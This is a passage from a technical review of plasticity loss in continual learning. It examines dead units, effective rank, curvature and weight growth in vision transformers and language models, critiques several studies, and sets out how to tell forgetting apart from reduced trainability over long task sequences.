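Random labels can help with this intermediate case. If the analyst labels the training images at random, features that separate trucks from foxes are of little use, and the model has to memorise the images. If it fails, that suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than the features. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) uses such tasks to measure trainability, which it defines as whether training can still fit the parameters to new tasks. Trainability fell in all of its task sequences, but an 18-layer residual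 network with a penalty on large weights kept nearly perfect training accuracy.

A network that trains well may still generalise poorly. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it, and also on data that arrived in stages. Methods that reset individual inactive units did poorly on test images. The paper relates this to an earlier finding that methods which maintain trainability improve generalisation only a little.

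### Signs inside the network

Researchers have proposed several internal changes that could make a network harder to train. The simplest is that units stop responding. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every image, the gradient through the unit is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues counted these dead units in a network that learned 800 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with the pixels shuffled differently. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units had died by the end.

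Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning in a network with normalisation layers. If a normalisation step directly follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged but halves the gradient. Plain gradient descent then takes a step half as large on weights twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. This is only approximately true of a ViT, because each module's output is added to a running sum before the next normalisation.

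A third possible cause is sharp curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the error shrinks only if η is below 2/h. If the curvature is 1 in the flattest direction and 10 in the sharpest, the learning rate must stay below 0.2, and the error in the flattest direction shrinks by less than 20% per step. If the sharpest curvature rises to 100, the limit drops to 0.02 and that error shrinks by less than 2% per step. Dohare and colleagues suggest that weight growth may slow learning by widening this range of curvatures.

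The fourth sign is a fall in effective rank, which measures how evenly a layer's features spread over different directions. Put the features of many images in a matrix, one row per image, and divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get p(1), p(2) and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(k) ln p(k))

If all four values are 0.25, the sum is ln 4 and the effective rank is exactly 4. If the values are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.18. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 4, but nearly all the variation in the second lies along a single direction.

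Studies also report a "stable rank", which has at least two definitions. Dohare and colleagues count how many singular values, added from the largest down, are needed to exceed 99% of the sum of all of them, which gives 4 for the second matrix. Sun and colleagues divide the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which gives almost exactly 1 for the same matrix. Stable ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

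A low effective rank may be harmless. Dohare and colleagues note that gradient-based training seems to favour low-rank solutions, and argue that such a solution becomes a problem when it is the starting point for the next task. A network that has just learned five classes needs only four directions to separate their averages, so a drop in effective rank in its last layers may mean that it learned the task well. It is fairer to compare its effective rank with that of a fresh network that has just learned the same task.

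Han and colleagues relate curvature, inactivity and rank to a single measure of each weight matrix W. The measure is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which is zero when W preserves all lengths and angles. If W scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.1, the sum is (4 − 1)² + (0.01 − 1)² = 9.98. They prove that smaller values give a tighter upper limit on curvature, a higher lower limit on rank and more even activity across units. The proofs assume idealised inputs, and the curvature proof also assumes ReLU units, so the results do not carry over directly to a ViT.

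None of these signs has proved to be a reliable measure of plasticity loss. In Dohare and colleagues' shuffled-digit experiment, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) increased plasticity loss without noticeably worsening dead units, weight size or effective rank. Shrinking the weights and adding a little noise almost eliminated plasticity loss, even though effective rank ended up lower than under ordinary training.

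Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found similar mismatches in language models. In a model with 53 million parameters outside the embedding layers, the average weight grew over the first seven cycles while learning on Vietnamese improved. In a model with 106 million, learning got worse from the eighth cycle, but the average weight shrank steadily from then until the twentieth. Attention heads that focused on very few positions became more common in the first model and less common in the second.

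Plasticity loss occurred even in models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt task changes are not its only cause. It began later in larger models. According to the fitted curve, a model with ten times as many parameters can train for about 6.7 times as long before its learning starts to decline.

### What an inactive unit means with GELU

The feed-forward units of a standard ViT use the GELU activation, GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It resembles ReLU but has no flat region of exact zeros:

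| Input | ReLU output | ReLU slope | GELU output | GELU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.083 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.000007 |

A GELU unit whose input stays near −1 still has a nonzero output and a usable gradient, but at −5 the gradient is so small that the unit has practically stopped learning. Because inactivity is a matter of degree, the count of inactive units depends on the threshold.

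Sun and colleagues call a unit active on an image if its output is above zero, and average this over units and images. A GELU unit with an input of −1 counts as inactive under this threshold, even though it can still learn. Because of the averaging, a unit that responds strongly to 5% of images and not to the rest counts as 95% "dead", although it may detect one class very well. A rise in the "dead" fraction could therefore mean that units are dying or that they are becoming more selective.

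Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead divide a unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the ratio is 0.01 or less. They say that with smooth activations such as GELU, a low ratio means that a unit contributes little, not that it is completely inactive. In one layer of their 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units were dormant. Since the ratios in a layer average 1, the remaining 5% must have averaged nearly 20. A few very strong units can therefore make all the others count as dormant. Of the three models they examined closely, the one with 12 million parameters had the most severe plasticity loss. Its number of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, although its learning kept getting worse.

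Smooth activations don't prevent plasticity loss either. In a small regression problem, Dohare and colleagues tested six activation functions, including Swish, which has nearly the same shape as GELU. The error fell at first and later rose with all six.

### Image classifiers that keep all their old data

The clearest early demonstrations come from convolutional networks. Dohare and colleagues trained a convolutional network on thousands of two-class ImageNet tasks, each with 1,200 training images. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did either little better than a linear classifier or worse than one, depending on the learning rate. The tasks were all about equally difficult, so the decline is direct evidence that the network had become worse at learning.

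Their class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, which kept all the old data, is closer to the running example. The continued network trained for 200 passes after each new group of five classes, or 4,000 in all, while each fresh reference network trained for 200. A lack of training therefore cannot explain why the continued network finished 5% less accurate.

Forgetting did not cause the deficit either. It would normally have hurt the earliest classes most, but Dohare and colleagues found no link between a class's accuracy and when it was added. Over the sequence, the share of units active less than 1% of the time rose quickly, and the stable rank fell. When they continually reinitialised a small number of little-used units, the deficit disappeared and the network reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes.

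These earlier results give little reason to expect a large loss of plasticity after ten tasks. In the class-incremental test, the continued network was ahead of the reference until it had learned 40 classes. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

Han and colleagues ran a similar test on a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. The model learned CIFAR-100 in 20 groups of five classes, with 100 passes per group and all the old data available. Before each new group, their method replaced weight matrices with the nearest ones that preserve lengths and angles. Other methods partly or fully reset the weights. Full resets caused a sharp temporary drop in accuracy, while their method caused almost none and gave strong results throughout. Since every method used the same data, their method's advantage over ordinary continued training suggests that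 the old weights were a poor starting point for learning new classes.

Resetting individual units worked well for Dohare and colleagues but performed poorly in Han and colleagues' experiment. Several differences between the two experiments could matter. Dohare and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and rotated the training images, while Han and colleagues used no such augmentation. They also used different optimisers. Neither experiment used pretrained weights, so neither shows how a ViT that starts with general features would behave.

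### A vision transformer over 200 tasks

Sun and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on plasticity loss in a ViT. Over their 200 five-class tasks, the continually trained ViT-B/16 averaged 59.0%, which was 14.9% below the model they reset before every task. This gap is probably in percentage points. A model that starts afresh each time should have a fairly steady average, and the reset model averaged 73.2% over the first 25 tasks. A gap of 14.9 points puts its average over all 200 tasks at 73.9%, whereas a relative gap would put it at 69.3%.

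Both models appear to have been trained from scratch. Sun and colleagues describe no pretraining for this experiment, and they reinitialise the reference model's weights for every task. Accuracies of about 74% among five classes are also very low for a pretrained ViT-B/16. A simple classifier that uses class averages of frozen pretrained features is more than 80% accurate among all 100 classes.

Because the models were not pretrained, the result is less informative about the running example, but it is more convincing evidence of plasticity loss. The reset model began each task with random weights and only the images of five classes. The continued model had learned from many more images. Over 200 tasks of five classes each, it trained on each of the 100 classes about ten times on average. It still learned the tasks less well than the reset model, so damaged features alone can't explain the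 gap.

Part of the accuracy gap could have two other causes. The reference model's optimiser was restarted for every task but the continued model's was not, so stale gradient averages could have held the continued model back. The continued model may also have fit the training images but failed to generalise, which the comparison can't rule out because it uses only accuracy on each task.

Effective rank stayed fairly stable in the early blocks but fell quickly in the later ones, where the weights also grew faster. The feed-forward modules had lower effective rank and faster weight growth than the attention modules at every depth. Within attention, the value matrices, which determine what information passes between patches, were less stable than the query and key matrices, which determine where it comes from. The class token kept its rank in the early blocks but lost much of it in the feed-forward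 modules and later attention layers.

When Sun and colleagues froze the first eleven of the twelve blocks, the model learned new tasks better than when all its weights could change. Freezing therefore prevented more damage than it caused, even though restricting updates usually limits new learning. It is unclear whether the frozen blocks held random weights or weights from an early task. In a pretrained ViT, the frozen blocks would hold useful features, so freezing might help more, but there might also be less damage to prevent.

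They also tested several remedies:

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Reinitialises little-used feed-forward units | Marginal gain |
| NaP | Adds normalisation and rescales weights | Negligible gain |
| CReLU | Replaces the activation function | 61.7% over the first 25 tasks, against 63.8% without it |
| TRAC | Adjusts the size of each update | Clear gain, with less weight growth and higher effective rank |
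| Their own optimiser | Shrinks updates in directions that recent gradients already favour | Slightly better than TRAC in most tests |

The methods that regulate updates worked best, but some of their benefit may come from correcting a learning rate that was too high for later tasks. Comparing the methods at several learning rates would test this.

These results also cast doubt on the claim that the feed-forward modules are the bottleneck. Those modules showed the worst signs of damage, yet reinitialising their units hardly helped, so the modules with the most abnormal measurements may not be the ones that limit learning. Han and colleagues likewise found that their method worked in ViTs when applied to the query and key matrices, but had no clear benefit in the feed-forward layers and could reduce accuracy there.

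### Whether rank collapse causes both failures

Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, argue that low rank makes a network both forgetful and hard to train. They say that as training confines the features to fewer directions, the network has no room left for new features and has to overwrite old ones to learn a new task. If they are right, an analyst would not need to separate forgetting from plasticity loss.

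One study measured effective rank and forgetting in four networks, none of them a transformer, on sequences of digit and CIFAR-100 tasks. In a simple network with no protection against forgetting, the effective rank of the features fell from about 45 after task 2 to about 12 after task 4, while forgetting rose sharply. With replay, the rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing.

But replay changes the training data, which could affect rank and forgetting separately. Some of their other results also don't fit the explanation. A recurrent network had low-rank features under every method, yet it hardly forgot with replay. In a residual network, LwF, which penalises changes in old outputs, led to the most severe loss of weight rank in the early layers, yet the network ended at nearly 60% accuracy, compared with about 20% without protection against forgetting.

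The CIFAR-100 scores are puzzling for a test that Zhu and Jin describe as class-incremental, with 20 tasks of five classes. A network that recognised only the newest five classes would average at most 5% at the end, while guessing among the five classes of each image's own task would average 20%. Replay with 2,000 stored images reached nearly 80%, more than the 76.13% that Dohare and colleagues' residual network reached with all the data. The model may have had to choose only among the classes of each image's own task. If so, the forgetting figures leave out most confusion between classes from different tasks.

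Evidence from other experiments goes against a single cause for forgetting and plasticity loss. When a head is trained on tasks in sequence with a frozen backbone, the rank of the features never changes, but accuracy on old classes can still collapse. In the shuffled-digit experiment, networks with lower effective rank kept almost all their plasticity. Zhu and Jin did not test new learning separately, so their correlation concerns forgetting and cannot show that the fall in rank also made the networks harder to train.

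### Evidence from pretrained vision transformers

Pretraining is long, so a checkpoint could have lost some plasticity before task 1. The held-out-task test would not detect this loss, because it measures only the change since pretraining. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) looked for such a loss by resetting some of a checkpoint's smallest weights before fine-tuning.

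They reset 5%, 10% or 25% of the weights in four different ways, which makes twelve variants. The new values were the average pretrained weight, that average plus a little noise, or random draws from a narrower or a wider distribution. They then fine-tuned each network once, on textures, brain scans or fruit, and repeated every experiment ten times. For an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16, the baseline and the most accurate variant compare as follows (mean ± standard deviation):

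| Dataset | No reset (%) | Best variant (%) | Gain (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 71.65 ± 0.89 | 71.81 ± 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Brain scans | 97.65 ± 0.46 | 98.00 ± 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.041 |
| Fruit | 89.90 ± 0.68 | 90.70 ± 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.064 |

The p-values overstate the evidence because Coetzer and colleagues picked the best of twelve variants and tested only that one against the baseline. Even if resets had no effect, the best of twelve would often beat the baseline by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and none of the results meets it. The texture result is also odd. Its gain is less than a fifth of the spread between runs, yet its p-value is lower than that of the fruit result, where the gain exceeds the spread.

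The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Coetzer and colleagues argue that weights close to zero receive negligible gradients and so stop learning. But in a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by the error signal at its output, so a small weight can have a large gradient. Replacing small weights with the average weight, which is normally close to zero, also changes the network very little. Replacing them with random draws changed it much more and consistently reduced performance. The experiment therefore gives at most weak evidence of a small plasticity deficit in the checkpoint, and none about what happens after a sequence of tasks.

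*Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (Odonnat, Chapel and colleagues, 2026) uses "plasticity" in a different sense, to mean the average change in a module's output divided by the change in its input. Fine-tuning worked better on attention and feed-forward layers, where this ratio was high, than on normalisation layers. The ratio can help in choosing which weights to train, but a high value does not show that a model has kept its ability to learn over a sequence of tasks.

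No published study appears to have run the held-out-task test on a pretrained ViT after a long class-incremental sequence. The closest substitute is the four-dataset experiment by Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues, in which a pretrained ViT learned aircraft and birds much less well than a fresh copy of the checkpoint. However, the experiment had no randomly initialised reference or training accuracies, so it cannot show whether the cause was damaged features or reduced trainability.

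*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports a milder loss of plasticity in language models. It fine-tuned a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters on mathematics, programming and question answering, with 20 passes over each dataset. Later tasks became only slightly harder to fit. Three tasks are too few to show what happens over a long sequence.

For sequences of about ten image tasks, indirect evidence also suggests that the transformer loses little trainability when the backbone changes slowly. Neither the rising probe accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ViT nor the gain on new classes from Gao and colleagues' freely trained adapter suggests a large loss. But probing does not train the backbone, and the adapter was not compared with a fresh copy, so a modest loss remains possible.

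## Running longer task sequences

A loss of plasticity too small to notice over ten tasks could become larger than forgetting over a hundred. Testing this requires longer sequences, which researchers most often create by splitting the same dataset into more tasks. But this also makes each task smaller, which can hide the loss of plasticity.

### Cutting the same dataset into more tasks

Sun and colleagues trained a ViT on sequences of several lengths, telling it which task each image came from. These are its average accuracies with no remedy for plasticity loss:

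| Dataset | Tasks | Classes per task | Guessing (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 57.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 66.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 4 | 25 | 70.93 |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 10 | 10 | 28.16 |
| ImageNet-R | 40 | 5 | 20 | 36.94 |
| ImageNet-R | 50 | 4 | 25 | 40.61 |

The ViT had fewer classes to choose from in longer sequences, which could make it seem to learn better. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, the ImageNet-R results are 20.2, 21.2 and 20.8, so nearly all of the original rise came from easier guessing. On CIFAR-100, a rise of 8.8 points remains on this scale, probably because there are fewer similar classes to confuse with the correct one. Plasticity loss could have grown in both sequences without lowering any score in the table.

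Splitting the same dataset into more tasks also shortens the training on each task. With 20 passes over the data, ten tasks of 780 steps become twenty tasks of 390, and the total stays at 7,800. If plasticity loss builds up with training steps rather than with task changes, the longer sequence is not a harder test of it.

In class-incremental learning, the final test covers the same classes however the dataset is cut, so final accuracies are at least comparable. Peng, Agterberg and colleagues (2024), in *LoRanPAC*, compared several methods on the 200 bird species of CUB-200 (final accuracy in %):

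| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ViT, class averages | 80.45 | 80.45 | 80.45 |
| Aper, adapted on task 1 only | 81.00 | 80.66 | 80.49 |
| L2P | 67.81 | 59.20 | 53.60 |
| CODA-Prompt | 71.29 | 60.18 | 36.39 |

Class averages are the same however the data is split into tasks, which makes them a useful control. Splitting the data into more tasks lowered the scores of the two prompt methods by 14 and 35 points, but the table cannot show why, because each doubling of the number of tasks also halved the data in each task.

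### Longer sequences with comparable tasks

To lengthen a sequence without shrinking its tasks, an analyst needs more classes, more datasets or repeats of the same classes.

| Design | Example | What still changes along the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger class pool | 100 tasks of 10 classes | Number of classes to choose from, up to 1,000 |
| Chained datasets | Seven datasets, each cut in two | Image style, difficulty and task size |
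| Recurring classes | 200 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100 | How often the model has met each class |

*CLARE* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger pool, a 1,000-class version of OmniBenchmark. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) chains CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, cars, birds, flowers, food and Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. It uses at most 128 training images per class, which keeps large datasets from dominating. The number of classes still differs, with 50 in half of CIFAR-100 and 100 in half of ImageNet-R, so the order of the datasets should vary between runs.

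If classes can recur, a sequence can be almost any length, since 100 classes give about 75 million different groups of five. Sun and colleagues reused classes this way in their 200-task experiment. The design is suited to studying new learning but not forgetting, because the model trains on a class again each time it returns. Familiar classes should also be easier to learn, so a decline in learning accuracy is stronger evidence of plasticity loss than it would be with new classes.

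None of these designs makes task 90 exactly as hard as task 5. Comparing the model with a fresh copy of the checkpoint on each task, or on every tenth one, corrects for the difference, and the analyst can then plot the gap between the two against the task number. The held-out-task test of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoids the problem.

One long run can also replace several short ones. If the method does not need to know the number of tasks in advance, the first ten tasks of a 100-task run are equivalent to a ten-task run with tasks of the same size. Forgetting is best compared over equal intervals, because the average at the end of the sequence mixes tasks followed by 99 others with tasks followed by only one or two. For example, the drop in accuracy on task 5 after ten more tasks, a(5,5) − a(15,5), can be compared with the same drop for task 85, a(85,85) − a(95,85), with only the task's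 own classes allowed as answers.

### When the learning shortfall would overtake forgetting

Suppose forgetting levels off at 12 points per task, while the learning shortfall is zero on task 1 and grows by 0.3 points with each task. The shortfall on task i is then 0.3(i − 1), which reaches 12 at task 41. Averaged over T tasks it is 0.3(T − 1)/2, which reaches 12 only at task 81, because the average still includes the early tasks that the model learned well. (Counting the newest task's forgetting as zero moves this to task 80.)

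Someone who mainly needs the newest classes should therefore start to worry about new learning at around task 41. For accuracy over all the classes, forgetting remains the larger problem for another forty tasks. Both dates depend heavily on how the shortfall grows:

| Learning shortfall | Newest task reaches 12 points | Average reaches 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.3 points per task from the start | Task 41 | Task 81 |
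| Grows by 0.1 points per task from the start | Task 121 | Task 241 |
| Stays at zero until task 31, then grows by 0.3 | Task 71 | Task 135 |
| Grows by 0.3 but stops at 10 points | Never | Never |

A crossover also requires forgetting to level off. If each task instead loses another 0.3 points every time a new task is learned, the average drop is 0.3(T − 1)/2. This equals the average learning shortfall at every sequence length, so the two never cross.

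Ten tasks are too few to estimate how fast the shortfall grows, since it reaches only 2.7 points by task 10. If individual tasks scatter around the trend by 2 points, the standard error of the slope is 2/√82.5 = 0.22 points per task, almost as large as the slope. With fifty tasks, the standard error drops to 0.02. Even a well-measured crossover does not show that the network has lost plasticity, because restrictions that tighten with every task produce the same curve.

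### Pretrained transformers over 50 to 200 tasks

Fu and colleagues compared methods on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA train low-rank updates for each task and merge them into one model. CLARE trains one shared adapter, but each task may change only 5% of the adapter weights that no earlier task has used. Final accuracy (in %) was:

| Method | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks of 20 classes | ImageNet-R, 50 tasks of 4 | OmniBenchmark-1k, 100 tasks of 10 |
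|---|---|---|---|
| Aper, adapted on task 1 only | 67.95 | 64.83 | 62.24 |
| EASE, one adapter per task | 76.17 | 70.63 | 53.54 |
| InfLoRA | 75.65 | 62.62 | 27.01 |
| SD-LoRA | 77.34 | 63.28 | 28.15 |
| CLARE | 79.73 | 76.52 | 66.88 |

The columns differ in dataset or task size, so comparisons are safest within a column. SD-LoRA beat Aper, the lowest scorer, by 9 points with ten tasks but trailed it by 34 points with a hundred. Aper's features never change after task 1, so they cannot deteriorate, but its low score in the first column reflects how little it adapts. A hundred rounds of training hurt the two methods with merged updates more than it helped them.

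Part of that harm is instability between runs. Over three random seeds, SD-LoRA's accuracy after 100 tasks averaged 13.27% with a standard deviation of 12.83 points, so the 28.15% in the table came from one of its better runs. But the pattern recurs on other data. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* split 300 scene classes into 30 tasks and then into 50. SD-LoRA's accuracy fell from 54.06% to 39.21%, while Aper's stayed at about 72.5%.

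Both studies report final and average accuracy but no learning accuracies, so SD-LoRA's loss could come from forgetting or from never learning later tasks well. If tasks are equal in size, final accuracy is the average of the accuracies on all T tasks, so accuracy on the newest task is at most T times the final accuracy. This limit is informative only when final accuracy is very low.

This limit changes the interpretation of an experiment by Fu and colleagues. When they removed CLARE's restriction and let every task change the whole adapter, final accuracy was 0.23% after ten ImageNet-R tasks and 0.04% after 100 OmniBenchmark tasks. Accuracy on the newest task was therefore at most about 2% on ImageNet-R and 4% on OmniBenchmark. A model that had learned the newest task well and forgotten everything else would have had a final accuracy near 10% on ImageNet-R and 1% on OmniBenchmark. Fu and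 colleagues describe the result as severe forgetting, but by the end, the model was failing to learn at all. Training may have diverged, or the adapter may have become untrainable, and only a record of training accuracy could help distinguish the two.

CLARE itself restricts new learning more and more as the sequence goes on. Its adapter has about 1.2 million weights. Task 1 may change some 59,000 of them, and task 100 only about 370. Whether this limits accuracy depends on the length of the sequence:

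- Over 50 tasks, adapters from a quarter of the normal width to twice the width all finished within 0.3 points of each other, so a shortage of weights was not the problem.
- When each task could take 10% of the unused weights instead of 5%, only three or four were left for task 100 to change, and final accuracy was 59.25% instead of 66.88%.
- Choosing each task's weights at random, instead of by how strongly they responded to the task, cost 0.5 points over ten tasks of ImageNet-R and 5.7 over the 100-task sequence.

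The 10% version shows how restricting updates can produce a shortfall that grows with the number of tasks. Fu and colleagues also attribute CLARE's lead over Aper to greater plasticity, but some of it may come from the head, since CLARE trains its head while Aper uses class averages.

Adding one class per step makes sequences longer still. Peng and colleagues did this with a frozen ViT, randomly expanding its features to 100,000 dimensions and fitting a head by least squares. Their method reached 88.19% on CIFAR-100 after 100 one-class steps, compared with 88.21% when it learned 20 classes at a time. On CUB-200, it reached 89.19% after 200 steps and 89.23% after ten. When the features are fixed and the head reaches the same solution whatever order the classes arrive in, a longer sequence does not by itself reduce accuracy.

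That is true only while the computation is accurate. RanPAC, which fits a similar head by ridge regression, averaged about 36% on two of the eight datasets when it learned one class at a time, with a spread of about 25 points between runs. It chooses the penalty on large weights by testing candidates on a small part of the training data, and with so few images the choice can be very poor. In two earlier failures with five classes per step, Peng and colleagues found stages at which RanPAC's accuracy was close to zero on the tasks seen so far. This differs from forgetting, which usually doesn't affect the newest task.

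### Why first-task adaptation collapsed at twenty tasks

The collapse of first-task adaptation on CIFAR-100 in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* looks like a striking effect of sequence length. But other backbones did not collapse in the same pipeline, which updates a ridge-regression head after every task:

| Backbone | 10 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
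|---|---|---|
| Frozen from the start | 84.61 | 84.64 |
| Adapters trained on task 1 | 90.80 | 89.39 |
| Low-rank updates trained on task 1, rank 64 | 90.62 | 3.36 |

The head can therefore handle twenty tasks. The low-rank version also reached 77.27% accuracy on ImageNet-R with twenty tasks, only 1.6 points lower than with ten.

The first task in the longer sequence had five classes instead of ten. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the same change lowered the accuracy of RanPAC with first-task adaptation from 90.04% to 88.73% on CIFAR-100. The loss can be larger where adaptation matters more. On ImageNet-R, Aper beat frozen class averages by 7.9 points when the first task had 20 classes, by 1.6 with ten and by 0.3 with five. Even with five classes, accuracy stayed close to that of the frozen model, so a small first task does not normally bring accuracy down to 3%.

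The results across ranks suggest instability. With twenty tasks, final accuracy was 15.95% at rank 4, 16.43% at rank 8, 88.91% at rank 16, 15.97% at rank 32 and 3.36% at rank 64. The study suggests that the updates either adapted too little or specialised too much in the first task. Too little adaptation cannot explain the failures at low rank, because features that barely changed should give accuracy close to the frozen ViT's 84.64%.

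A numerical failure is plausible. The head stores R, the inverse of the feature matrix FᵀF plus a penalty λ on the diagonal, and updates it for each task's features F:

R → R − RFᵀ(I + FRFᵀ)⁻¹FR

In exact arithmetic the result is still the joint head, but on a computer each subtraction introduces rounding errors that carry over into later updates. Peng and colleagues tried this type of update and found that it could not maintain good accuracy and that the errors accumulated over longer sequences. In their expanded features, the largest and smallest eigenvalues differed by a factor of about 10¹⁶, roughly the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

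A small first task could make such a failure more likely. The pipeline expands the features to 8,192 dimensions, but 2,500 images can span at most 2,500 of them. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 5,692, the first inverse depends entirely on λ, which the study's main experiments choose using the first task alone. Sequence length and first-task size could therefore both contribute to the failure through their effect on the arithmetic.

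Alternatively, training the low-rank updates may have failed at some ranks and ruined the features. The average accuracy over the twenty stages, 19.80%, is consistent with either explanation. A model that recognised only one task's worth of classes at each stage would average 18%, and one that worked well for three or four stages before failing would average about 20%.

Solving the regression once on all the stored features, in double precision and with a larger λ, would help show whether the features or the head caused the failure. If accuracy recovers, the head was at fault. To separate the effect of sequence length from that of first-task size, an analyst could adapt the model on ten classes and then add the other 90 classes five at a time. The published evidence suggests that the 3.36% result comes from a fragile set-up, so it is little help in judging how well first-task adaptation holds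 up over longer task sequences.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

Standard benchmarks replace all the classes at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tested whether this abruptness contributes to plasticity loss. In one experiment, a small network was trained to memorise random labels for handwritten digits that changed with each task. With abrupt changes, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

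In the gradual version, the target for each image moved in small steps from its old label to an even spread over all labels, and then to its new label. The network lost less plasticity as the steps got smaller. With fifty steps between tasks, training accuracy stayed almost perfect. A one-block text transformer gave similar results when each intermediate dataset mixed old examples with new ones.

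The paper's explanation is that a small change in the task moves the nearest minimum of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. Its proof assumes that each new task's loss is the previous task's loss with the weights passed through a linear map close to the identity. This assumption guarantees that an equally good solution always lies nearby, which is much of what the proof needs to show. Class-incremental learning also doesn't fit the assumption, since new classes add outputs to the model.

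Mixing old and new examples is also a form of replay, so a class-incremental model trained this way would probably forget less. A higher final accuracy would therefore not show that it had kept more plasticity, and the analyst would need to compare learning accuracies. Still, if old classes keep appearing in practice while new ones arrive a few at a time, a benchmark with abrupt changes may exaggerate plasticity loss.

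Gradual change may only delay plasticity loss, since the language models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mixture of languages. After 475 billion tokens (word fragments) of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it had at its first test. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

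### Model size and the start of plasticity loss

The same study provides a formula for when the decline begins. For each model size, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the task after which learning on Vietnamese stopped improving and began to get worse. They fitted the relation

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of tasks and P the number of parameters outside the embedding layers. The table compares some of the measured values with those the formula gives:

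| Parameters (millions) | Measured start of decline (tasks) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

Larger models clearly last longer, but individual sizes can be far from the curve. To check the formula at a larger scale, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for that size.

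Applying the formula to a ViT is a conjecture, and it is unclear whether to count tasks, updates or tokens. For the 86 million parameters of ViT-B/16, the formula puts the start of the decline at 47 tasks. But each language task had 5 billion tokens and 9,537 updates, far more than a ten-class image task. The decline would start at about 580 tasks of the running example if we match the number of updates, and at about 12,000 if we match the number of tokens, counting each image as 197 tokens.

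Some effect of size is plausible because the architectures are similar. Like the ViT, the language models normalise before each module and use GELU. But the training is very different. The language models started from random weights and received fresh text for each task, whereas a pretrained ViT makes repeated passes over a few thousand images. It is also unclear how much of the ViT's pretraining should count towards T.

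The formula also predicts when learning starts to get worse, not when the decline becomes serious. The 27-million-parameter model began to decline after 16 tasks, but its learning on Vietnamese did not fall below the level of its first test until 64.

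## Choosing a remedy and checking the diagnosis

Trying a remedy also tests the diagnosis, because each diagnosis implies that a particular change to the training will help. If a biased head causes most of the accuracy loss, refitting the head should recover most of that accuracy. If a penalty limits new learning, weakening it should raise accuracy on new classes. If accuracy doesn't improve as predicted, either the diagnosis was wrong or a second failure is hiding the effect.

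### What each change should do

The table gives the expected result of four changes when only one failure is present. Resetting here means returning backbone weights to their pretrained values before the next task.

| Change | Biased head | Lost features | Restricted updating | Plasticity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the head on all classes | Old classes recover | Old classes recover little | New classes stay weak | New classes stay weak |
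| Replay old images during training | Old classes improve | Old classes improve if replay starts before the damage | New classes improve little | New classes improve little |
| Loosen the restrictions | Old classes stay weak or get worse | Old classes get worse | New classes improve | New classes improve little |
| Reset weights before the next task | Old classes get worse | Old classes get worse, new ones may improve | New classes improve little | New classes improve, old ones get worse |

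The analyst should compare remedies by learning accuracy on new classes and final accuracy on old ones. The average over all classes can hide a remedy's effects, because a reset that fixes plasticity loss may raise accuracy by 15 points on the newest task and lower it by as much on an older one.

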